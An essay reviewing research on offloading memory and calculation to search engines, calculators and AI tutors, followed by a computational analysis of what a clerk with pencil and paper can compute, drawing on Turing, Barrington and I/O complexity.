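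Despite its title, the study did not involve the internet, as The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out. The magazine added that people might have done the same after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to friends. The result is similar to the finding that people memorised less of a pattern when they could easily look back at it. It is evidence about external stores in general, and gives no reason to think that search engines are worse than paper.

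Other researchers have twice tried and failed to replicate another of the four experiments. People answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. Then, while keeping a six-digit number in mind, they pressed a key to show whether each word they saw was red or blue. If a word's meaning is already on someone's mind, it distracts them and slows their response. After hard questions, people were especially slow with words such as "Google", and Sparrow, Liu and Wegner concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

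Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, reports that Camerer and colleagues repeated Sparrow's experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect. It was one of 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature* whose repetitions they published in 2018. Sparrow objected that they had shown the same words repeatedly, had given people a new number only once per block of words instead of before each word, and had used computer terms that had gone out of date since she ran the original experiment in 2006.

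Hesselmann changed all three things and still did not find the effect. After hard questions, the 89 people in his analysis responded to internet words in an average of 821 milliseconds and to other words in 825. By his calculation, the results were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. He left out participants over 44, a departure from his published plan, and explained that the original participants had been students.

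These failures do not count directly against the finding about saved and erased statements, because neither team tested recall. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate effect overall. But they mixed memory tests with brain measurements and people's ratings of their own minds, so the average does not measure how much less people remember. The individual results also ranged from a fairly large effect in the opposite direction to one of more than four standard deviations, which is far larger than psychologists normally see. Their finding that people with more knowledge are less affected fits Hirsch's argument, but it is subject to the same problems as the studies behind it.

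A newer meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading* (2026), covers offloading in general rather than search engines. It found that people differ less from one another on memory tasks when they offload. These differences shrank more when people had to offload than when they could choose, and more for remembering to do something later than for remembering past material.

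We would expect this if external stores help most where memory is worst, which favors Chollet's view. But Hirsch predicted that the internet would widen the gap between people who know a lot and people who know little. Both could be right, because someone with a poor memory can read a reminder to call the dentist as well as anyone else, while an entry on planets is most useful to people who already know some astronomy.

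### Confidence after a search

People who search for information may also overestimate what they know. The best-known evidence for this is a 2015 paper by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which reported nine experiments, according to the Wikipedia article *Google effect*. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) summarises their finding as people mistaking access to information for knowledge in their own heads.

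Other researchers have found similar effects. Adrian Ward had people answer trivia questions either with Google or on their own. According to Nature, those who used Google later expressed more confidence in their own memory. Akgun and Toker describe an experiment in which Hamilton and Yao gave a ten-question quiz to three groups. They told one group it could use Google, told another not to, and gave the third no instructions about it. The first group rated their own minds more highly than the other two did.

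Akgun and Toker compared the same 164 American students with and without a search engine. The students rated themselves higher when they had one, and those who initially rated themselves lowest changed most. The second result may partly be a statistical effect, since people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time.

The scale used in these studies asks people how well they think, how well they remember and how well they can find information. Someone with a search engine can find information better, so part of a higher rating may be accurate. The higher rating is mistaken only if people also believe that they remember or think better. That mistake matters because people seldom look up what they believe they know. A parent who once read how to treat a burn may feel sure of the steps, then find they can't remember them when a child is burned and the phone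 is in another room.

Adhikari suspects that AI chatbots strengthen the illusion, because a chatbot's clear explanation can feel like one's own understanding. The idea came to Adhikari while writing a thesis. After hours of asking chatbots questions, Adhikari had a vivid sense of having done research but could explain little unaided. Adhikari suggests ways to test the idea but offers no measurements.

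### Relying on what other people know

Psychologists and teachers who want people to keep knowledge in their heads can now also draw on neuroscience. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) explain that when someone remembers a fact, many of the neurons that were active when they learned it become active again. A few of these neurons can activate the rest, so a small cue may bring back a whole memory and whatever the person has connected with it. Recalling a fact also strengthens the memory, and someone who always looks it up misses that practice.

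Knowing a fact is different from knowing where to find it. A student can remember that an AI system can explain photosynthesis without remembering anything about how plants turn sunlight into energy. The difference matters when nobody has asked about photosynthesis. On a visit to a greenhouse, a student who knows that plants use carbon dioxide may guess why the grower pumps extra gas into the air, while a student who knows only where to find the explanation has nothing to prompt that guess.

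Oakley and colleagues also link the use of external memory aids to the recent fall in average IQ scores in several rich countries. This claim is much more speculative. As they partly acknowledge, schools, media and many other things changed over the same decades, and the fall in national averages alone cannot show which change caused it. They recommend that people use the new tools but also keep exercising their memories.

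One reply is that nobody has ever kept everything they needed in their own head. Long before the internet, Wegner proposed that couples and colleagues share a "transactive memory", in which each person remembers some things and knows whom to ask about the rest. A man whose wife knows all the family birthdays doesn't need to learn them. Chollet makes the same point on a larger scale when he describes human intelligence as largely contained in civilization.

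This is true, but people who rely on an expert usually let the expert apply the knowledge as well, as a patient lets a surgeon operate. The dictionary gave the child a correct definition, but the child had to apply it. Miller and Gildea thought a human tutor would be much better, because a tutor could notice and correct the misunderstanding. A chatbot is closer to a tutor than a dictionary is, since a child can show it the sentence about the soup and ask whether it makes sense. But the child has to suspect that the sentence might be wrong, unless the chatbot checks it without being asked.

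Another reply is that people can use the memory they save for something else. Nature attributes this view to researchers who regard offloading as a sensible adaptation. The experiment in which people learned a second list better after saving the first supports this view. But that experiment lasted minutes, so it does not show whether people who no longer spend years of schooling on facts would learn something more valuable or learn less.

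How much people lose by looking facts up instead of remembering them also depends on which facts they are. A chemist loses very little by looking up a solvent's boiling point in a table, but someone who also had to look up what "solvent" and "boiling point" mean would get little from the table.

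## Calculators in place of arithmetic skill

A calculator, unlike a table of boiling points, can give answers that nobody has stored in it, so it might replace a skill as well as a memory. That would make Chollet's claim about tools much stronger. Researchers have been testing the idea in schools since pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s.

### Multiplying 38 by 52

Many people who multiply 38 by 52 in their head first work out 38 × 50 = 1,900. They remember that number while they work out 38 × 2 = 76, then add the two to get 1,976. With a calculator, they don't have to remember the 1,900. Their working memory is no larger, but the task needs less of it, which is as useful here as having more.

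Suppose someone means to enter 38 × 52 but types 38 × 25. The calculator gives 950, which is correct for the numbers typed, and nothing on the screen shows that there was a mistake. A person who rounds the original numbers to 40 × 50 and gets 2,000 will see that 950 is less than half of what it should be. This estimate takes very little working memory, but it requires knowledge. The person has to know that 4 × 5 is 20 and to put the two zeros back, and has to be in the habit of estimating before accepting an answer.

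Someone who types 38 × 25 instead of 38 × 52 can also catch the mistake in other ways. The answer must end in 6, because 8 × 2 is 16, so 950 cannot be right. Typing the numbers again would usually work too, unless the person misread 52 as 25 and does so again. Casting out nines, a traditional check that compares the sums of the digits, would fail because 52 and 25 have the same digits. Estimation tends to miss small errors. Someone who typed 38 × 53 would get 2,014, which is closer to the estimate of 2,000 than the correct answer, 1,976.

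A calculator can multiply, but its user has to know that the problem calls for multiplication and notice when the result can't be right.

### Schoolchildren with calculators

Many parents and teachers feared that children who used calculators would never learn arithmetic. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, 1986) examined this fear in a meta-analysis of 79 research reports on pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school. It covered basic operations, problem solving and attitudes to mathematics.

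Pupils who had calculators during tests scored much higher than those who did not, on both basic operations and problem solving, whatever their age or ability. Pupils who had used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did no worse than other pupils on tests that forbade them, and average pupils sometimes did better. In fourth grade, however, at about age nine or ten, long use of calculators seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

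In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (2003), Aimee Ellington combined 54 mostly newer studies of school pupils. Pupils again improved at operations and problem solving when they had calculators in lessons and in tests. When they had calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered pupils' skills. Both meta-analyses also found that pupils who used calculators had better attitudes to mathematics.

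When pupils do better at long division with calculators, the improvement mainly reflects the calculator's ability to divide. The result for problem solving is more interesting, because pupils have to choose the operation themselves. Hembree and Dessart thought that pupils with calculators computed more accurately and also chose better methods. If so, the calculator freed some of their attention for the harder part of the problem, much as saving one list of words helped people to learn the next.

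The results on tests without calculators are reassuring about schools that teach arithmetic and also allow calculators. They are little evidence about people who never learn arithmetic, since these pupils were still having ordinary lessons. The fourth-grade result could be a fluke, as one grade among thirteen may stand out by chance. But American children of that age spend much of their time on long multiplication and division, so the result may also mean that calculators do harm when they replace the skill a class is trying to learn.

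Research on nurses is less encouraging about how people choose an operation. Suppose a doctor orders 75 mg of a drug that comes as 50 mg per 2 ml. The nurse should give 75 ÷ 50 × 2 = 3 ml. A student who divides 50 by 75 instead will get 1.33 ml, less than half the dose, and a calculator will do either calculation accurately. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review of research on how students learn to solve such problems, covers three studies of calculators. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. In another, calculators did not help with conceptual problems. The third found no significant differences.

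*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites Ellington's study alongside newer ones that link calculator use with weaker mathematical skills. But people who find arithmetic hard have more reason to use a calculator, so this link may not mean that calculators do harm.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis tested whether people notice when a calculator gives a wrong answer. They asked American university students to solve problems with an on-screen calculator, which they had secretly programmed to give false answers to some of the problems. The false answers simulated the errors people get on ordinary calculators when they mistype or use the wrong method. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if the student retyped the whole calculation or gave the correct answer despite what the screen showed.

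In the first study, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two problems. In the second, it added 120% to the same two, and it also gave answers of an impossible kind to two others. The results for students who used the calculator were:

| Calculation | Correct answer | Answer shown | Suspicious students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942, first study | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12, first study | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
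| 1,994 − 1,942, second study | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12, second study | 563.83 | 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7, second study | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, second study | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Before the second study, the researchers tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on 61 students in all, and only the largest made students much more suspicious. Few students saw each error size, so this threshold is only approximate. But on the division problem, most students did not catch even an answer more than twice the correct value.

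A rough estimate would have exposed the smaller error too. Because 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600, the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12 must be less than 600, so 648 is impossible. The experiment can't show whether the students were unable to estimate or didn't bother. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it.

In all three studies, students who scored higher on a test of numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers) were more likely to become suspicious when the calculator gave a wrong answer. They still used the calculator as much as everyone else, even for −9 × −7.

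The wording of the problem also mattered. Half the students saw only numbers, and the other half saw a familiar situation, such as finding the 1994 age of a grandmother born in 1942. In the second study, the calculator gave her age as 114. Students who saw the familiar version were much more likely to be suspicious. A comparison of the studies showed that the larger error made no significant difference to students who saw only numbers. An answer of 114 is unremarkable for a subtraction, but it stands out as a grandmother's age because people know how old grandmothers usually are.

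In the first study, waiting four seconds for the calculator's answer did not make students more suspicious. In the third, the researchers offered some of the best performers a gift card, which didn't help significantly either. The prize was only five dollars, so it may not have been much of a test, although these students scored higher on numeracy than those in the earlier studies.

In the students' defence, calculators almost never malfunction, and checking every answer by hand would use up most of the time the calculator saves. The students resemble the people who did not notice that experimenters had added a word to their stored list.

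One problem in the second study shows how students can get a wrong answer even when the calculator works correctly. The students had to simplify −5.25². By convention, one squares first and applies the minus sign afterwards, so the answer is −27.5625. Only 7 of the 120 students got it right. Most of them correctly used the calculator to multiply 5.25 by itself, but then gave a positive answer because they mistakenly thought the minus signs would cancel out.

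### AI help with mathematics practice

An AI chatbot can do much more of a problem than a calculator can. A student can paste in the whole question and get a method as well as an answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when students practise with such a tool and then lose access to it.

Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in the experiment in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems on it, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their books and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model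 but had correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and was instructed to give hints and never the full answer.

Converted to marks out of 100, with adjustments for differences such as students' earlier grades, the results were:

| Practised with | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

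Compared with students who had only books and notes, those with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The 17% gap amounts to only five or six marks out of 100, because everyone's scores were low. Even so, students who practised with GPT Base did worse than if they had practised without it.

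Most students using GPT Base seem to have asked for the answer and copied it. GPT Base was right only about half the time, so it might have taught them the wrong methods, but Bastani and colleagues give two reasons to think that this was not the main problem. First, when GPT Base tended to use a faulty method on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Second, its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty methods did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily.

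The students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, which resembles the misplaced confidence people show after searching online. Like the students with the rigged calculator, they also missed errors.

The calculator studies found little or no harm when the tool was taken away, but this experiment found harm. The most likely explanation is that a student who solves a word problem with a calculator still practises choosing the operation, while one who copies from GPT Base doesn't practise even that. GPT Tutor made students do some of the work themselves, and the harm almost disappeared. But it did not raise their exam scores, so their much higher practice scores reflected the tutor's help more than any new skill.

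### Later evidence on AI tutors

When a draft of the Turkish study appeared, The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, cautioned that it was a single experiment in one country. Several later studies are relevant to the result.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 354 people on fifteen fraction problems. Some had help from the newer model GPT-5 on the first twelve, then lost it without warning. On the last three, they did worse and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout. This suggests that a better model does not prevent the drop in performance. But people who have just lost help may be annoyed or out of practice, so a drop within minutes does not necessarily mean they will know less next week.

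*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for lasting effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that students solve by manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, but did not detectably change in fifth grade, where children probably had less access to chatbots.

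On supervised tests, college students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who used to have a 60% chance of getting one right would then have a 53% chance. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose. A change in teaching probably wouldn't improve students' results on unsupervised tests while worsening them on supervised ones, so AI is the likely explanation.

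However, Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using a chatbot, and the supervised result rests on only 6,698 answers. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study supports the Turkish experiment but is much weaker evidence about cause.

Other experiments have found no harm, or even some benefit. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found that chatbots could help or hinder students on programming courses, depending on how the students used them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people were given mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. People with ChatGPT's hints learned more than people with none, and their gains did not differ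 significantly from those of people with tutors' hints.

Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish experiment, has since helped test a more structured tutor. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right. The clearest sign of lasting improvement came when the AI was part of a program that required three correct answers in a row, but this result was only marginally significant.

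These findings are compatible with the Turkish results. Students seem to learn less when the AI solves problems for them, and they may learn a little more when it helps them solve problems themselves. The evidence for reduced learning is stronger than the evidence for lasting gains.

### What later tools take over

Chollet could reply that his claim is about people with tools, and that nobody has to take the tools away. The Turkish students did better while they had theirs. This is a good reply for calculators, which are cheap, always at hand and almost never wrong. It was a poor reply for GPT Base in 2023, because students couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the reply is becoming stronger.

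A student who copies a correct solution from the chatbot has contributed almost nothing to it. The student gets the answer quickly, but the exam scores suggest that they understand the problem less well than someone who practised without the chatbot.

Chatbots can also take over some of the checking if they have enough information about what the user was trying to do. A tool that receives only 38 × 25 can't detect that the user meant 38 × 52. If the user photographs an order for 38 chairs at $52 each, a chatbot can work out the total and point out that $950 is far too low. But if the user photographs last month's order by mistake, the chatbot may give a correct total for the wrong order.

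## A clerk with pencil and paper

Before electronic computers, observatories and insurance companies employed clerks, called "computers", to do long calculations by hand. A clerk multiplying two ten-digit numbers had the same narrow working memory as anyone else, but could write down each partial product and continue. Otto used his notebook to retrieve facts he had once known, while the clerk used paper to hold intermediate results, each needed for the next step.

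### Turing's analysis

The mathematician Alan Turing made such a clerk the basis of his definition of computation. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to say exactly which numbers someone could calculate by following fixed rules. He reduced the clerk's work to a few essentials:

1. The clerk writes on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. A single long strip of squares will do, because nothing depends on the paper having two dimensions.
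2. There are only finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would look too much alike to tell apart.
3. The clerk can see only a limited number of squares at one moment, which Turing called B. To see more, the clerk has to look again.
4. The clerk can be in only finitely many "states of mind", again because some would otherwise be too similar to tell apart.
5. In one step, the clerk can change one symbol or look at other squares a short distance away, and may also change state of mind. The present state of mind and the symbols in view settle which step comes next.

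Turing anticipated the psychology of working memory in his remarks about the third point. People treat 17 as a single symbol, he wrote, but nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A reader looking up Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long mathematical paper would have to compare the digits one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. Turing didn't give B a value, because his argument works whether the clerk can see a hundred squares at once or only one.

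He also explained why limiting the states of mind barely restricts what the clerk can calculate. A clerk who would need a more complicated state of mind can write more symbols on the paper instead. In an extreme version, the clerk does one step, leaves a note explaining how to continue, goes away and forgets the work. On returning, the clerk reads the note, does one more step and writes the next note, and the calculation still reaches the same result.

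Turing used this analysis to argue that a machine can calculate whatever a clerk can. Chollet's claim about tools depends on the converse, that a clerk can calculate whatever a machine can. This is easier to show, because anyone who can follow a table of instructions can do by hand what the machine does. The clerk can keep the table on the desk instead of learning it. Turing described a universal machine that works in a similar way, reading a description of any other machine from its strip of paper and then producing the same results. In 1956 the engineer Claude Shannon showed that a universal machine needs only two internal states if it has enough different symbols.

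A small internal memory therefore does not limit what a person can compute, given unlimited paper, unlimited time and no mistakes. Some problems still cannot be solved this way, but machines cannot solve them either. Turing proved in the same paper that no general method can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0.

### Deutsch on human understanding

David Deutsch draws a much bolder conclusion from universality. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

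Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But if people lack something that no automation could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

The first half of this argument is sound if the aim is to obtain an answer, but a person can obtain an answer without understanding it. One participant in the discussion gives the example of the Ackermann function, which combines two numbers and gives enormous results even for small inputs. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, this participant could probably work out its value for 5 and 5, but would not come to understand the result by doing so. Another participant says that a child in kindergarten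 could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic. The child would not know what the steps were for, and could not work out a forgotten step again.

A defender of Deutsch can fairly reply that he never equated computing with understanding, since the passage treats the two possibilities separately. But then Turing's result supports only the first half of his argument, and the second half is weak. An explanation with nothing supernatural in it might still be a billion pages long, with no shorter version. Deutsch can point out that scientists have often found short explanations for things that once seemed hopelessly complicated, such as the paths of the planets. That is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one to find.

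Another participant says that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so people are not, and that a limit on quantity is in practice a limit on what they can understand. Someone else replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. This reply fails for some values of the Ackermann function. Its value for 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, which would fill several pages. Its value for 4 and 3 has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could make enough paper to write it down.

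In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that such limits are more than practical, and that how efficiently one can compute something matters to philosophy as well as to engineering. Suppose a clerk does one step a second. A method that requires 500 steps for 500 items takes just over eight minutes. One that requires 500 × 500 steps takes about three days. But if every extra item doubles the work, 500 items require about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ steps, and no clerk or machine will ever finish.

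How much a fast machine helps depends on which of these methods the problem requires. A machine a billion times faster than the clerk does the three-day job in less than a thousandth of a second. But when every extra item doubles the work, the same machine can handle only about 30 more items than the clerk in the same time, because doubling 30 times multiplies the work by about a billion.

### An odd or even number of switches

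Towell's objection to Chollet concerns joint patterns, such as every page of the notebook having an even number of 1s. Suppose someone sets each of 500 switches by tossing a coin, and a clerk has to find out whether an odd number of them are on. Checking any 499 of the switches gives the clerk no clue to the answer.

The clerk goes through the switches in order and has to remember only one word, starting with "even" and following this table:

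| Word in mind | Next switch is off | Next switch is on |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

If the first four switches are on, off, on and on, the clerk thinks "odd, odd, even, odd". The final "odd" is correct because three of the four switches are on. After 500 steps the clerk has the answer.

Towell overlooks this method when he calls such patterns "invisible", because he considers only groups of the original variables. At the three-hundredth switch, the clerk relates only two items, the word in mind and the switch in view, but the word depends on all 299 earlier switches. An intermediate result can thus hold information from any number of variables in one place in working memory, as a chunk does, although the clerk needs no long practice to form it.

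Computers routinely break non-linear interactions into parts. This answers an objection Towell could make, that odd and even are unusually easy and that nobody can break down the non-linear interactions in the patterns he has in mind. A program that models 500 interacting variables combines a few stored numbers at a time, millions or billions of times. Many of these operations may happen at once, but each is small enough for a clerk. If an ordinary computer can detect a pattern, a series of small steps can detect it. The difference lies in how many steps there are and how long each one takes.

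Most possible rules about 500 switches can't be applied in a short series of steps. Shannon showed this in 1949 by counting that there are far more rules than short procedures. Applying a typical rule would require looking up the answer in a list of all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible settings, which no machine could store. Such rules are therefore not evidence that machines have an advantage.

Real clerks also make mistakes, and one slip is enough to turn "odd" into "even". If a clerk slips once in a thousand steps on average, the answer will be wrong about 32% of the time. With paper, the clerk can divide the switches into ten rows of 50, go through each row twice, write down both results and repeat any row where they differ. That reduces the chance of a wrong answer to between 2% and 3%, but roughly doubles the work.

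### Finding an unknown rule

The clerk with the switches knew what to count. Suppose instead that a lamp is connected to seven of the 500 switches and lights when an odd number of those seven are on. The clerk has a pile of records, each showing how all 500 switches were set and whether the lamp was lit, but does not know which seven switches control it.

A clerk testing one combination per second would need about 47 million years to try all 1.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations of seven switches. The clerk could not narrow the search by looking for individual switches that correlate with the lamp, because none do. Even knowing the positions of six of the seven correct switches does not help predict whether the lamp is lit.

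If the records contain no errors, however, the clerk does not have to try the combinations. A small case with three switches shows why:

| Record | Switches that are on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Lit |
| 2 | B and C | Lit |
| 3 | A, B and C | Not lit |

Records 1 and 3 differ only in switch C and in whether the lamp is lit, so C must be connected. In record 2, B and C are on and the lamp is lit. If B were also connected, the number of connected switches that are on would be even and the lamp would be off, so B is not connected. A must then be connected, or the lamp would not have been lit in record 1, so the lamp depends on A and C.

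The same reasoning works for 500 switches. The clerk can treat each record as an equation and combine the equations to eliminate one switch after another, much as schoolchildren solve for x and y. This takes slightly more than 500 records and about 21 million additions of single digits. At one addition a second, the work would take about eight months without rest, compared with 47 million years. Each addition involves at most two digits, so working memory is no obstacle.

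A clerk who can operate the switches has an even easier task. The lamp changes whenever the clerk flips a connected switch and at no other time, so 500 flips are enough to find the connected switches. A scientist who can do experiments is in this position, but an astronomer or a historian usually has to rely on records.

The elimination method works because the clerk already suspects that the lamp follows an odd-or-even rule. Someone who had never thought of such a rule could study the records for years without finding it. Neither the paper nor the method provides that idea, although writing it down uses working memory only briefly.

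Elimination fails if enough of the records contain errors. If one lamp reading in ten is wrong, a combination of two records is correct 82% of the time, because the result is right when both readings are right or both are wrong. A combination of ten records is correct about 55% of the time, and a combination of twenty about 51%. Eliminating 500 switches means combining hundreds of records, so the results are hardly better than coin tosses.

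The clerk could still recognise the right seven switches if somebody pointed them out, because those switches would correctly predict the lamp in about 180 of 200 records, compared with about 100 for a wrong combination. But finding them may require trying an enormous number of combinations. A computer testing a billion a second could get through all the groups of seven in 17 days, but the search is impractical for the clerk.

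Connecting 20 switches instead of seven gives about 3 × 10³⁵ combinations, and the same computer would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. Some methods are better than trying every combination, including one that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000, but nobody knows a fast one for large problems. Cryptographers have designed ciphers that are secure only if no fast method exists.

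This problem is also hard for a machine that takes in all 500 switches at once. In 1993 the computer scientist Michael Kearns proved that no method can efficiently learn odd-or-even rules if it relies only on averages over many records, even when the records are free of errors. The usual way of training neural networks relies heavily on such averages. If a network does learn a pattern among hundreds of variables from records alone, the pattern was probably partly visible in smaller groups of variables, and this guided the training. In their strictest form, the joint patterns that Towell describes are therefore among the hardest for machines to learn, too.

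### Five states of mind

The clerk needs only two states of mind to tell whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. To find out whether more than half of the 500 switches are on, the clerk could keep a running total on paper. In 1986 the mathematician David Barrington proved that a clerk with just five states of mind could do it without writing anything, even though keeping count mentally would seem to need hundreds.

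This clerk can look at the switches as often as necessary and follows a fixed list of instructions. Each instruction names one switch and tells the clerk which state to move to if that switch is on. The simplest useful example tests whether switches A and B are both on. The clerk starts in state 1 and follows four instructions, ignoring any whose switch is off:

| Instruction | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
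|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If A is on, go to | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2. If B is on, go to | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3. If A is on, go to | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. If B is on, go to | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If only A is on, the clerk goes from 1 to 2 and back, because the third instruction reverses the first. If only B is on, the clerk goes from 1 to 3 and back, because the fourth reverses the second. But if both are on, the clerk goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and then to 3. So the clerk ends in state 3 if both switches are on and in state 1 otherwise.

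There are simpler ways to check two switches, but this one can be extended to more. The four instructions together act like a single instruction, since they either move the clerk to a different state, whichever state the clerk started in, or leave the state unchanged. After renumbering the states, one can use all four in place of a line such as "If A is on". Testing whether A, B, C and D are all on then takes 16 instructions. If the clerk has four states or fewer, this construction stops working after a few rounds of substitution, because the moves cancel out even when all the switches are on.

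Barrington's theorem covers every rule built from "and", "or" and "not" in a small number of layers. This large class includes majority votes and the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. If the rule has d layers, the list needs at most 4ᵈ instructions, which is about a million for ten layers and a trillion for twenty. A clerk who followed one instruction a second would take about 35,000 years to follow a trillion.

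A clerk who kept a running total on paper could find out in a few minutes whether most of the switches were on. For rules of this kind, paper can save an enormous number of steps, though the clerk could reach the answer without it.

The clerk is only an illustration, as Barrington was writing about circuits and abstract programs. A person also has far more than five states. Someone who can remember any three-digit number has a thousand. The list of instructions is itself an external store, and the clerk has to keep the right place in it.

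### The cost of a small memory

Barrington's list is a very inefficient way to make up for a small memory. For ordinary calculations on paper, computer scientists have worked out more exactly how much work a small memory adds. They count transfers, each of which moves one number between a large, slow store and a small, fast one. The slow store might be a disk in a computer, and for a clerk it would be the paper.

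Hong Jia-Wei and H. T. Kung studied the multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers, in *I/O Complexity* (1981). Suppose one table lists the quantity of each of 100 goods that each of 100 shops orders every week, and another lists the price of each good in each of 100 weeks. To find one shop's bill for one week, a clerk multiplies each quantity by that week's price and adds up the 100 results. There are 10,000 bills, so calculating all of them takes a million multiplications.

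Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two n × n tables in this way, with room for M numbers in the fast memory, takes on the order of n³/√M transfers. A larger memory reduces transfers because one can use each number more often before putting it away. Someone who can hold a ten-by-ten block from each table has 200 numbers and can do 1,000 multiplications with them, using each number ten times. Doubling the rows and columns of each block takes four times as much memory and lets one use each number twice as often, so halving the transfers requires about four times the memory.

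Their formula leaves out a constant. Tyler Smith and colleagues supplied it in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017), showing that the minimum number of transfers is about 2n³/√M. For the shops, n is 100. If the clerk can hold four numbers in mind (M = 4), in line with Cowan's estimate of working memory, the minimum is 2 × 1,000,000 ÷ √4, or about a million.

The clerk could get fairly close to that figure by working on one shop's bills for two weeks at once. Two of the four places hold the running totals, one holds the quantity, and the last holds first one week's price and then the other's. This takes three readings for every two multiplications, or about 1.5 million readings in all. A machine with room for both tables reads each of the 20,000 numbers once and writes 10,000 results, for a total of 30,000 transfers, and the clerk needs at least 33 times as many.

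This comparison is again an illustration, since the formula describes computers with two levels of memory. A person must also hold carried digits in working memory and would probably write out each multiplication separately, so the true number of transfers would be higher.

The clerk also has to do the million multiplications. At ten seconds each, they take ten million seconds, or about 116 days without rest, while a laptop needs about a thousandth of a second. A larger working memory would shorten the clerk's time only if it also made the clerk multiply faster. The formula also assumes the standard method. Volker Strassen published the first method that needs fewer multiplications in 1969, but such methods still need hundreds of thousands for tables of this size.

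Offices used to handle such work by dividing it among many clerks. A thousand clerks with copies of both tables could each calculate ten of the bills and finish in less than three hours. This fits Chollet's view that human intelligence lies largely in civilization. But dividing the work this way requires the parts to be independent. If each step needs the result of the one before, as when a weather forecaster calculates tomorrow's conditions from today's and the next day's from tomorrow's, extra clerks can share the work within a step but cannot start on later ones.

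### Ten bits a second

How long a transfer takes depends on how fast a person can take in information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the overall rate of human thought and action at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They use the game of Twenty Questions as a comparison. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have chosen from about a million possibilities, or 20 bits, in a few seconds.

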